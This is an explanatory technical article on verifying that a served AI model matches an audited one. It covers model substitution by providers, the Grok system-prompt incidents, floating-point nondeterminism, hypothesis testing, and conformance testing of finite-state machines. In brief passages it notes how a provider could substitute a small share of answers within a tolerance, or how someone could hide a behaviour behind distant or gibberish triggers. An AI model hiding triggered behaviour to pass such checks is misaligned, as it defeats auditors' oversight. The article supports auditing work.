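# Certifying that a deployed AI model matches the approved one: conformance testing, probe selection and the limits of black-box checks

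## What has to match, and what counts as a match

Certifying the conformance of a deployed AI model means establishing that the model answering requests at a live service is the one an auditor examined and approved. The two can differ because the model is not examined where it is used. After the auditor approves a model, a company loads a model onto its own computers and sells access over the internet, and people outside the company see only the responses to their requests.

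The approved model is the exact model, with its settings, that the auditor examined. The served model is whatever answers requests at the service. The provider is the organisation that runs the service, whether or not it also developed the model. The certifier, which could be a regulator, an audit firm or a large customer, has to decide whether the served model matches the approved one.

Providers have ordinary reasons to serve a different model. A smaller or compressed model costs less to run because it needs less hardware, and when one model is busy, a provider may send requests to another (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 with the files Meta had released, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. A compressed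 copy or a wrongly implemented setting would also produce a difference, so these results need not mean fraud.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes regulators as assessing a service once and then assuming that it keeps serving the same model. That assumption is awkward to check from outside. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors typically see a fixed, user-facing interface and can't control the provider's sampling or view its logs.

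### What the certifier has to freeze

A comparison needs a fixed reference, and a model's name is not one. Two services can both offer "Llama 3.1 70B" and behave differently without either of them lying. At approval the certifier has to record at least the following:

- the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and numbers them;
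- the chat template, the fixed markup that the software wraps around a user's message before the model processes it;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation;
- the sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the choice of each token;
- the filters that block or rewrite requests on the way in and answers on the way out;
- the routing rules, which determine which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request;
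- the numerical precision, meaning how many bits the computer spends on each number.

In everyday speech, "the model" means only the weights. Incidents with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, show why the rest belongs on the list. Chauvin and colleagues count three in 2025 in which X users got a Grok with an altered system prompt.

In February users noticed a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that an xAI co-founder confirmed the change, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said the company had reverted it. On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. xAI admitted that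 this change had bypassed its code review, in a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

The July incident was worse. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, which xAI traced to an update that had added old instructions to the system. The update ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. If xAI's accounts are right, a certifier who compared only the weights would have passed Grok on all three occasions.

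After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that anyone could review them, but this did not help much in July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found a suspicious line in the published instructions, which xAI had updated days earlier. The line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed different wording, including a line about being "not afraid to offend people", and the software developer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of the published prompts. A published prompt is a claim about the service, and the certifier has to check it like any other claim. The July case also adds the code that assembles the prompt to the list above.

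### How a language model produces a token

A language model writes one token at a time. For the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold more than 100,000 of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With z_i for the score of token i and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

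where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 87% and the last token's falls below 2%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so at T = 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

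The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability at T = 1. The values here are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Some services return log probabilities along with the text. These help because a single answer then gives several measured numbers, while the text alone shows only which token the model produced.

Quantization and fine-tuning, two common changes to a model, both alter these scores. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so the model needs much less hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Rounding changes each weight slightly, which changes the scores. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, and its effects spread beyond the subject of those examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could then detect the change from how it continued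 Wikipedia paragraphs. A certifier's probe (one test input with its recorded answer) therefore need not be about the exact subject of the new training examples.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

At any temperature above zero, random sampling can produce different tokens for two identical requests, and the outputs develop separately after the first difference. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but in practice the outputs can still vary.

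The reason is that a floating-point number keeps only a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models. The next number above 1.0 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum, 0.0043, is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1.0 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.0. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

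Such errors are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the same model, given the same question, put "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each run, and the answers diverge from there. They ran several models in 12 hardware set-ups, varying the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviation was 1 point. In FP32 the variation on AIME disappeared.

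Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order of additions changes from one request to the next because the batch size changes. A server groups incoming requests to save time, and its routines split their sums differently for groups of different sizes. The size of the group depends on how many other people are using the service, which nobody sending a request can see or control. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changes to parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. That was the usual explanation, but *Defeating Nondeterminism* argues that it is mostly wrong, since running the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same processor gives results that agree to the last bit.

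The laboratory asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

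This repair slows the server down. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, includes it as an option, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging. Turning off batching would also work, but according to *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, this severely reduces how many requests a server can handle. A certifier who wants repeatable answers should therefore require them in the terms of approval, because few providers will offer them voluntarily.

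Answers that are repeatable on one machine can still differ from those on another. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same model files on identical hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. Answers were perfectly repeatable within each format, but 49% to 100% of greedy answers differed between the two, depending on the model and the task. The differences began where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. In 30 of one small model's 59 diverging answers, the top two BF16 scores were exactly equal at the step where the answers diverged.

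### Five standards of match

"The same model" can mean at least five things, which the table lists from strictest to loosest. For each standard, the last column gives a change that violates it but still meets the next one down.

| Standard | The served model matches if | A change that fails here and passes one row down |
|---|---|---|
| Same files | every stored file is identical to the approved copy | repackaging the same weights into a different number of files |
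| Same outputs, bit for bit | the same request, with the same random seed, returns exactly the same tokens | a new random-number generator for the sampling step |
| Same output distribution | for every prompt, every possible answer has the same probability as before | switching from BF16 to FP16 |
| Distribution within a stated tolerance | the distance between the two distributions stays below a limit fixed in advance | a watermark that shifts word choice throughout but leaves exam answers alone |
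| Same result on selected properties | listed measures, such as test scores or refusal rates, agree | none: this is the loosest, and any change outside the listed properties passes |

File identity belongs at the top of this ordering only when the certifier also fixes the prompt, the precision and the rest of the configuration. It is the strictest standard for what is on the disk, but it doesn't cover how the provider runs those files. Du and colleagues used identical files in both of their arms, and most of the answers still differed for several models. The Grok incidents are another example if the "files" are only the weights. Verifying file identity also requires evidence from inside the provider's machines, such as remote attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and data it has loaded.

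Bit-for-bit equality, by contrast, is easy to check from outside, but an ordinary honest service fails it, as the Feynman experiment shows. It is usable only if the provider runs the model deterministically on hardware and software that the certifier can reproduce.

Researchers have mostly settled on defining a match as equality of distributions, which removes the problem of random sampling. Gao and colleagues require P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for the prompts the certifier cares about, where P and Q are the probabilities that the approved and served models, respectively, give answer y to prompt x. Taken literally, this is still too strict, because a change in numerical precision shifts the probabilities slightly, and a good test would flag that shift given enough samples.

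Hence the tolerance. One way to state it uses the total variation distance, which for a given prompt x is

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|

The distance d is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any set of answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never give the same answer. The certifier picks a limit ε and accepts the service if d is at most ε. Alternatively, as in *API-TAIL* (2026), the certifier can accept any service whose answers could have come from one of an agreed set of legitimate configurations.

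A numerical limit lets a provider answer a small share of requests with any other model. Suppose the provider answers a share ρ of requests (the substitution rate) with another model P′ and the rest with the approved model P. Then Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρP′, so Q − P = ρ(P′ − P), and the distance is d(P, Q) = ρ · d(P, P′). Since no distance exceeds 1, a substitution rate at or below ε always stays within the limit, however bad the substitute. A tolerance of 0.01, chosen to allow for rounding errors, therefore also lets the provider replace one answer in a hundred with anything at all. A list of legitimate configurations avoids this, because a mixture with another model is not on the list.

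Comparing selected properties takes little work and is familiar, and sometimes it is what the certifier wants. In one test by Du and colleagues, a 3-billion-weight model wrote short programs in both number formats. The token sequences were identical on only 26.2% of problems, but on 97.6% the programs either both worked or both failed. Someone buying a coding tool would count that as a match. The weakness of this approach is that it can miss differences in properties that aren't on the list. Gao and colleagues note that a test of task accuracy can find no difference between two models whose distributions differ, and that greedy answers reveal only each model's most likely token. Safety approval often depends on rare behaviour, which a short list of averages is likely to miss.

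### What the certifier can see

With black-box access, the certifier sees only the text of the answers. Grey-box access adds some output probabilities, usually the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens. White-box access means seeing the weights. Often the certifier has white-box access to the approved model, or at least a trusted copy to run, but only black-box access to the deployed one.

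The provider decides how much of a model's output to show. In a March 2025 survey of services, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 tokens, Together.ai for a single token, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock for none. Chauvin and colleagues found log probabilities at 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models. Providers can also reduce access later, as several large ones did when they removed or restricted a control after researchers showed they could use it to reconstruct a model's full scores.

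A certifier with grey-box access to log probabilities can't rely on simple equality checks either. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Whether the certifier uses text or probabilities, it has to compare two sets of noisy measurements statistically.

### Reading a test

A hypothesis test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, which here is that the served model matches. The certifier works out which results would be surprising if that were true, then collects data and flags the service if the result is one of them. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a matching model, and its power is the probability that it flags a model that doesn't match.

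Suppose the approved model, asked to choose heads or tails, answers "heads" 70% of the time. The certifier decides in advance to ask the service 100 times and flag it if "heads" comes up 60 times or fewer, or 80 times or more. The test flags a matching service about 4% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. If the served model's true figure is 50%, the test flags it about 98% of the time, which is the test's power against that change. The power drops to 54% if the true figure is 60%, and to about 6% if it is 68%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

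Often the approved model's exact probabilities are unknown, so the certifier has to sample answers from both the approved and deployed models and can compare them with a permutation test. The certifier measures the gap between the two sets of answers, then pools them, splits the pool at random into two new sets, measures the gap again, and repeats this many times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all of the random ones, chance alone would rarely produce it. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, and the usual convention is to flag a difference when it falls below 5%. At that threshold, a certifier who ran the test every day on a service that always used the approved model would still get about 18 false alarms a year.

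A test's power to detect a changed model depends heavily on the kind of change. Gao and colleagues' main test, which used 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, had a median power of 77.4% against a range of quantized and watermarked models, but it did much worse against a model served in FP16 when the reference used full precision. When Cai and colleagues applied the same method to smaller models that they had quantized to 8 bits, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which was also their false-alarm rate. In those cases a pass was almost no evidence that the model matched, since the altered model would have passed about as often as the original.

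Failing to find a difference is therefore not proof of a match. If "heads" comes up exactly 70 times in 100, the result matches the approved model's 70% rate, but it is also consistent with any true rate from about 60% to 79%. More samples would narrow that range but provide no information about prompts that nobody sent, and a served model could differ on any of those. To generalize from a finite number of probes to every possible input, the certifier has to assume something about what kinds of system could be producing the answers.

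## Test suites that prove equivalence for finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is a simple system with a limited number of internal conditions, or states, whose response to an input depends only on that input and the current state. Engineers describe vending machines, telephone exchanges and network protocols this way. Testers have known since the middle of the last century how to prove that such a machine matches its specification. If they can name in advance a suitable set of machines that a black box might contain, a finite number of tests can show that the box behaves exactly as specified for every possible sequence of inputs, including the infinitely many that nobody tried.

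The specification corresponds here to the approved model. The black box, which the testing literature calls the implementation, corresponds to the served model.

### Mealy machines and their states

Most of this work concerns Mealy machines, which give exactly one output for each input. A Mealy machine has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a finite set of inputs I, and two functions. When the machine is in state q and receives input i, the output function λ(q, i) gives its output and the transition function δ(q, i) gives its next state.

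*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) uses the example of a turnstile with two states and two inputs, a coin (c) and a push on the bar (p).

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked (start) | c | none | unlocked |
| locked | p | blocked | locked |
| unlocked | c | none | unlocked |
| unlocked | p | free | locked |

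A tester sees a machine's inputs and outputs but not its state. Two states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both, and two machines are equivalent if their starting states are. A tester cannot tell equivalent machines apart. If two states are not equivalent, some input sequence, called a separating sequence, produces different outputs from them. For the turnstile, a single push is enough, because the bar gives way in only one of the two states.

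To design tests, the tester calculates two sets of sequences from the specification. A state cover, P, contains, for each state, a sequence that reaches it from the start. For the turnstile, P = {ε, c}, because the empty sequence, ε, leaves the bar locked and a coin, c, unlocks it. A characterisation set, W, contains a separating sequence for every pair of non-equivalent states. For the turnstile, W = {p}.

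Finding W for a larger machine is routine. The tester first groups the states that give the same output for every input. If some input sends two members of a group to different groups, the tester separates them, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each round adds at least one group, so a machine with n states takes at most n − 1 rounds, and no separating sequence needs more than n − 1 inputs.

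### Why no finite suite works without an assumption

*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite test suite, there is a machine that passes every test but is not equivalent to the specification. Suppose the longest test has 1,000 inputs. A turnstile that works normally for the first 1,000 inputs after it is switched on, then jams, would pass the whole suite. It would need only about 2,000 states to keep track of the input count and whether the bar is locked.

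The tester therefore has to choose a fault domain, the set of machines assumed to include the implementation. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that is not equivalent to the specification fails at least one test. If the implementation belongs to the domain and passes every test in a complete suite, it must be equivalent to the specification. A failed test, however, proves a mismatch whether or not the implementation belongs to the domain.

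The traditional fault domain is the set of machines with at most m states. If the specification has n states, the implementation can have up to k = m − n extra states. Setting m above 2,000 would put the jamming turnstile in the domain, so a complete suite would have to expose it.

Complete test suites can be very large. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the paper from which the field grew, contains the standard worst case, the combination lock. Suppose the specification is a one-state machine, a ten-digit keypad that never opens anything. A keypad with a secret four-digit code behaves identically until someone enters the code. It needs only four states, to record whether the user has entered zero, one, two or three correct digits so far, and a wrong digit returns it to the first state. There are 10,000 such machines, one for each code, and a complete suite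 for machines of up to four states has to detect all of them.

Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't shorten the suite much, because each keypress completes at most one four-digit code. Trying all 10,000 codes therefore takes at least 10,000 keypresses. A fifth state raises this minimum to 100,000, and a sixth to a million. The exponential growth comes from the fault domain, so it affects every method that guarantees coverage of the domain.

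Moore described thought experiments rather than a practical procedure. Hennie (1964), in *Fault Detecting Experiments for Sequential Circuits*, designed input sequences to check whether a physical circuit followed its table of states. These experiments were easiest to apply when the circuit had no more states than the table and a single input sequence could tell all the states apart. Otherwise they became cumbersome. Hennie wrote that further work was needed on practical experiments "in which the number of states may increase appreciably".

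### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a general recipe, now known as the W-method. For a fixed number of extra states, its cost grows only polynomially with the size of the specification. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the suite as

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

where I^(≤k+1) is the set of all input sequences of length at most k + 1, including the empty one, and the dot means joining every sequence on its left to every sequence on its right. In practice the tester does the following:

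1. Choose k, the largest number of extra states that the implementation might have.
2. Calculate the state cover P and the characterisation set W from the specification.
3. Join each sequence in P to each sequence of up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and join each result to each sequence in W.
4. Delete every test that is merely the beginning of a longer one, since running the longer test also gives its outputs.
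5. Reset the implementation before each remaining test, send the inputs, and compare the outputs with the specification's.

P takes the implementation to where each state of the specification should be. The first k arbitrary inputs then reach any extra states, which could be up to k steps away. One more input tests each transition from the states reached so far, and W checks where that transition led.

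The proof that this is enough has two steps. Suppose that no two of the specification's n states are equivalent, and that the implementation has at most n + k states and passes every test.

The first step is to show that the sequences in P · I^(≤k) reach every state of the implementation. The suite includes P · W, so the tester has seen the implementation respond to W in n different ways after the n sequences in P. Those sequences therefore lead to n different states, which leaves at most k others. The tester moves outward from the n states one input at a time and reaches at least one new state at every step until none remain, so k steps are enough.

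The second step shows that no input sequence, however long, can make the two machines' outputs differ. Suppose both machines receive a sequence σ from P · I^(≤k) and then one more input, i. The suite contains σ, then i, then each sequence in W, so both machines give the same output to i and enter states that respond identically to W. By the first step, some sequence τ in P · I^(≤k) takes the implementation to the same state as σ followed by i. The implementation passed the tests that begin with τ, so the specification's state after τ also gives these responses to W. Because W separates all the specification's states, the specification must be in the same state after τ as after σ followed by i. So τ takes both machines to the same pair of states as σ followed by i. Since τ is in P · I^(≤k), the same argument applies to the next input, and to every input after that.

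This argument requires W to separate the specification's states from each other, but not the implementation's extra states. The tester can therefore construct W despite knowing nothing about those extra states.

### The turnstile, worked through

With k = 0, the tester assumes that the implementation has at most two states. Joining one sequence from each of {ε, c}, {ε, c, p} and {p}, in that order, gives five different tests: p, cp, pp, ccp and cpp. Running pp and cpp also covers p and cp, which are their beginnings, so three tests remain: pp, ccp and cpp.

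| Test | Correct outputs | A faulty turnstile that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| pp | blocked, blocked | a push on the locked bar unlocks it |
| ccp | none, none, free | a second coin cancels the first |
| cpp | none, free, blocked | the bar stays unlocked after someone goes through |

These tests use eight inputs in total. Each of the four entries in a two-state table has three possible outputs and two possible next states, so the table can be filled in 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. Only the correct one passes all three tests.

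Trying every transition once takes a single test, pccp, but can miss a transition that leads to the wrong state. The turnstile that stays unlocked after someone goes through gives the right output at all four steps, because its only error is in the state it reaches after the last one. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, calls this a transfer error, as opposed to an operation error, where the output is wrong. Trying every transition once catches all operation errors, but the W-method catches both kinds because it follows each transition with W.

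With k = 1, the tester allows for a third state, and there are six tests with 22 inputs in total: ppp, pcp, cccp, ccpp, cpcp and cppp. Of the 531,441 possible three-state tables, every one that behaves differently from the turnstile fails at least one test.

Each extra state doubles the suite, so k extra states require 3 · 2^k tests. Ten extra states require 3,072 tests and 20 require 3,145,728. This is about as slowly as a suite can grow, because the turnstile has only two inputs, and with more inputs each extra state multiplies the suite by a larger number.

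### Making the suite smaller

In general, the W-method produces on the order of n² · |I|^(k+1) tests, where |I| is the number of inputs (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*). The n² comes from combining up to n sequences that reach the specification's states with up to n − 1 sequences that tell those states apart. The exponential factor comes from the arbitrary inputs between the two. Larrauri and Bloem describe these inputs as unavoidable and the W-method as optimal in the worst case.

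When k = 0, the number of tests is manageable. Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three software designs, deriving the tests from each design and checking the results against what the software was supposed to do. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, averaging four inputs each, which revealed eight errors. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that trying each transition once, or even each pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed. The third design, from telephone switching, needed 135 tests, but Chow had carefully checked only a few of them by the time of publication.

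In all three cases, Chow assumed that the correct design had no more states than the written one. The paper acknowledges that this limit comes from human judgment.

Later methods shorten the suite mostly by applying less of the last factor, W. *Test Selection Based on Finite State Models* (Fujiwara, von Bochmann and colleagues, 1991) introduced the Wp-method, which applies all of W only after the sequences in P · I^(≤k). After the final arbitrary input, the tester looks up which state the machine should be in and sends only the sequences that separate that state from the others. The HSI-method uses such state-specific sets throughout, but the sets for any two states must share a sequence that separates them. The H-method picks separating sequences pair by pair while it builds the suite, so it can reuse sequences already in the suite. The Wp and HSI methods don't shorten the suite for the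 turnstile, because W contains only one sequence.

Leaving out some of the arbitrary inputs saves more tests, but requires stronger assumptions. Kruger and colleagues describe a coffee machine with four inputs, a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. In an incomplete model of the machine, the tea and espresso buttons never change its state. With k = 2, the W-method suite for that model has 112 tests. If the tester assumes that these two buttons are not needed to reach any hidden state and leaves them out of the middle section, 12 tests remain, one of which still reveals the model's error. Real systems have similar structure. One industrial model that the paper discusses has roughly 100 inputs that always lead to the same dead end. Testers cannot confirm from outside a black box that an input is irrelevant, so Kruger and colleagues mix suites built on different assumptions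 and favour those that have already found errors.

### Where would a bound on the states come from?

None of these savings helps the tester choose k. Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016) write in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* that an upper bound on the number of states is hard or even impossible to find in practice. Hardware has finite memory, so a bound always exists, but Peleska (2008) points out in a tutorial on Chow's theorem that this bound is far too large to use. Every extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. If the turnstile's controller has one spare byte of memory, it could have 512 states instead of two. Then k is 510, and the W-method requires about 10¹⁵⁴ tests.

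Testers who pick k = 1 or k = 2 usually do so because the suite is small enough to run, rather than because they have reason to believe the number. Others give up completeness and sample. Smetsers and colleagues drew tests at random from a version of the Wp-method whose middle sections averaged about eleven inputs, and applied them to the programs in a 2016 software-verification competition. They separately ran a fuzzer, a tool that mutates inputs and keeps those that make the program execute new code. On the nine problems about which error states a program could reach, the fuzzer found more error states overall, but on some problems the sampled tests found ones the fuzzer had missed.

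### Counting steps instead of states

Vaandrager and Melse presented a better assumption at the CONCUR conference in 2025. Their fault domain limits how far away the extra states can be, without separately limiting their number. Given a set A of input sequences, usually the specification's state cover, the domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k further inputs.

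The idea is that when a bug creates extra states, a user can usually reach them within a few steps of normal operation. An engineer could have an informed opinion on this claim about how software fails, but would find it much harder to judge whether a program contains 57 states or 5,000.

This domain can contain very large machines. Suppose A has n sequences, which between them reach n states, and there are l inputs. These states have nl outgoing transitions. The sequences in A themselves use n − 1 of these to get from state to state, which leaves nl − n + 1 that could lead somewhere new. Each new state has l outgoing transitions of its own, so the number of possible new states multiplies by l at each further step. The largest machine in the domain therefore has

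n + (1 + l + … + l^(k−1)) · (nl − n + 1)

states. Vaandrager and Melse apply this to a model of the TCP server (the software that manages internet connections) in the operating system FreeBSD 10.2. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the domain admits machines of up to 55 + 14 · 661 = 9,309 states.

Under the traditional assumption, a W-method suite with k = 2 covers implementations of this server with up to 57 states. The same suite also covers the new domain. It combines 55 access sequences with 13³ = 2,197 three-input middle sections, for about 121,000 combinations before the endings from W are added. A computer can run that many tests. Covering 9,309 states under the traditional assumption would require k = 9,254, and the number of middle sections would have more than 10,000 digits.

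The larger guarantee needs no extra tests because the W-method's proof uses the limit on the number of states only in its first step, to show that P · I^(≤k) reaches every state of the implementation. For the new domain, this is assumed, and the second step still holds.

Vaandrager and Melse also add to the domain all machines in which two different sequences from A lead to equivalent states. These machines can be of any size, but they are easy to detect. In the specification, the two sequences lead to states that W distinguishes, so a machine where they lead to equivalent states must produce a wrong output after one of them. The enlarged domain contains the traditional one, and a suite that covers the enlarged domain is k-A-complete.

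The paper's main theorem gives a sufficient condition for a suite to be k-A-complete, and suites from the Wp and HSI methods always satisfy it. The condition addresses a weakness that appears when a method uses only part of W. A single extra state can respond to one separating sequence like state 1 of the specification and to another like state 2. If the tester reaches that state by two routes and tries a different sequence each time, the tester will mistake it for state 1 on one route and state 2 on the other. The condition prevents this by requiring the tests to include a common sequence that would expose the inconsistency. A computer can check a suite against the condition in time proportional to the square of the suite's size, so a certifier could verify somebody else's suite. Some suites that fail the condition are still complete.

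### A suite that loses the larger guarantee

Some of the methods that produce the smallest test suites do not cover the new domain, and the turnstile example shows why. SPYH, one of these methods, produces five tests for the turnstile when one extra state is allowed: cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp. These tests use 20 inputs in total, compared with 22 for the W-method's six tests, and they are complete for machines with up to three states.

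Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty turnstile with five states that passes all five tests. After the first customer pays and walks straight through, the bar stays blocked for the next customer even if they pay. The W-method's test cpcp exposes the fault, because the final push should give "free". All the extra states are within one input of the states that ε and c reach, so the machine belongs to the new domain with k = 1.

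The SPYH suite contains the sequence coin, push, coin, push, but only inside pcpcp, after an initial push. In the specification, pushing the locked bar changes nothing, so it should not matter whether the sequence comes before or after that push. For implementations with at most three states, the other tests justify checking the sequence only after the push. The faulty machine has five states, and the initial push moves it to a different state, from which it works correctly.

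Two related methods, H and SPY, fail in a similar way on other small examples. All three methods produce shorter suites than the W-method, which is a good reason to choose them if the bound on the number of states is trustworthy. If the bound is a guess, saving two inputs on the turnstile does not justify the risk of such a failure.

### What the tester still has to assume

The new domain still requires an assumption that nobody can verify from outside. For any k small enough to test in practice, it excludes a turnstile that jams after 1,000 inputs and one that opens for free after a secret pattern of 20 coins and pushes. Accidental bugs may well tend to lie close to normal use, but someone who hides a behaviour deliberately has every reason to put it further away. Each additional step adds only one state to the machine but multiplies the tester's work by the number of inputs.

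Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall inside their fault domain. The nearest evidence they cite is an experiment by Hübner and colleagues, who systematically inserted bugs into software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W and Wp methods detected significantly more of these bugs than random testing, even when the faulty program was outside the traditional fault domain. This result is encouraging about the tests, but it doesn't show how many of the bugs were inside Vaandrager and Melse's domain.

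The choice of A also affects which faults a suite catches. Vaandrager and Melse give a three-state specification with two equally good state covers, one built from input a and one from input b. The suite built from b is complete for machines with up to three states, but a faulty machine in the domain based on the a cover passes it. A report that an implementation passed a k-A-complete suite therefore has to state both A and k.

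Chow also requires a specification that defines a response to every input in every state, has no two equivalent states, and starts from a fixed state. The implementation must accept the same inputs. The tester must be able to return the implementation to its starting state before each test, and *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) still assumes a reliable reset. If something survives the reset, such as a stored counter, the next test does not start from the intended state. Hierons, in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine*, notes that resets can raise the cost of testing and make it less effective, and looks for test sequences that use as few resets as possible.

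Finally, the machine has to be deterministic, so that the same inputs from the same state always produce the same outputs. This condition is the easiest to relax. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves the W-method complete for a similar fault domain that extends beyond deterministic machines. But the number of tests still grows with the number of states and with the number of inputs raised to the power k + 1, and a language model has enormous numbers of both states and inputs.

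## What changes when the system under test is a neural network

A language model at temperature zero fits the definition of a Mealy machine. Its inputs are tokens, and its state is the text so far. When it receives a token, it adds the token to the text and outputs the most likely next token. The tester can reset it by starting a new request, which begins with an empty text. The number of states is finite because the context window limits how many tokens the model can process at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) similarly describes text generation as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

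In theory, then, the W-method works for any model service that answers deterministically, but the number of possible texts makes it impractical. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each extra token multiplies that number by 128,256.

| Tokens in the text | Distinct texts | Time to send them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,256 | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 | 16.4 billion | 4.6 hours |
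| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 67 years |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 million years |
| 5 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 trillion years |

A W-method suite starts from a state cover, which needs a sequence for every state, so the suite is at least as long as the cover. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number of states at about T^K for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K. With a window of 131,072 tokens, that number has about 670,000 digits. The paper also estimates the number of meaningful texts as T · b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. If b is 10, there are still about 10²⁴ meaningful texts of 20 tokens. Testing only meaningful texts wouldn't be enough either, because someone hiding a behaviour could use gibberish as the trigger.

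Testers usually can't tell how many states a black-box program has, but this problem disappears with a language model, because its states are its possible texts. If the certifier assumes that the served system chooses each token from the text alone, with the same vocabulary and context window as the approved model, then every token leads to the same next state in both systems, and only the outputs can be wrong. A suite that tries every transition once is therefore complete. It can't omit any transition, because the fault domain includes systems that differ from the approved model after only one text, and only a test that passes through that text can detect such a system.

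Testers of ordinary software can often shrink a huge input set by grouping inputs that the software should treat alike and testing representatives of each group. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* shows how a complete suite over a finite set of concrete inputs can test a machine whose transitions depend on conditions, such as whether an amount is over 100. This works only if every machine in the fault domain treats the inputs in each group alike. Nobody has identified such groups for prompts, and even if the approved model treated a group of prompts alike, a changed model might not.

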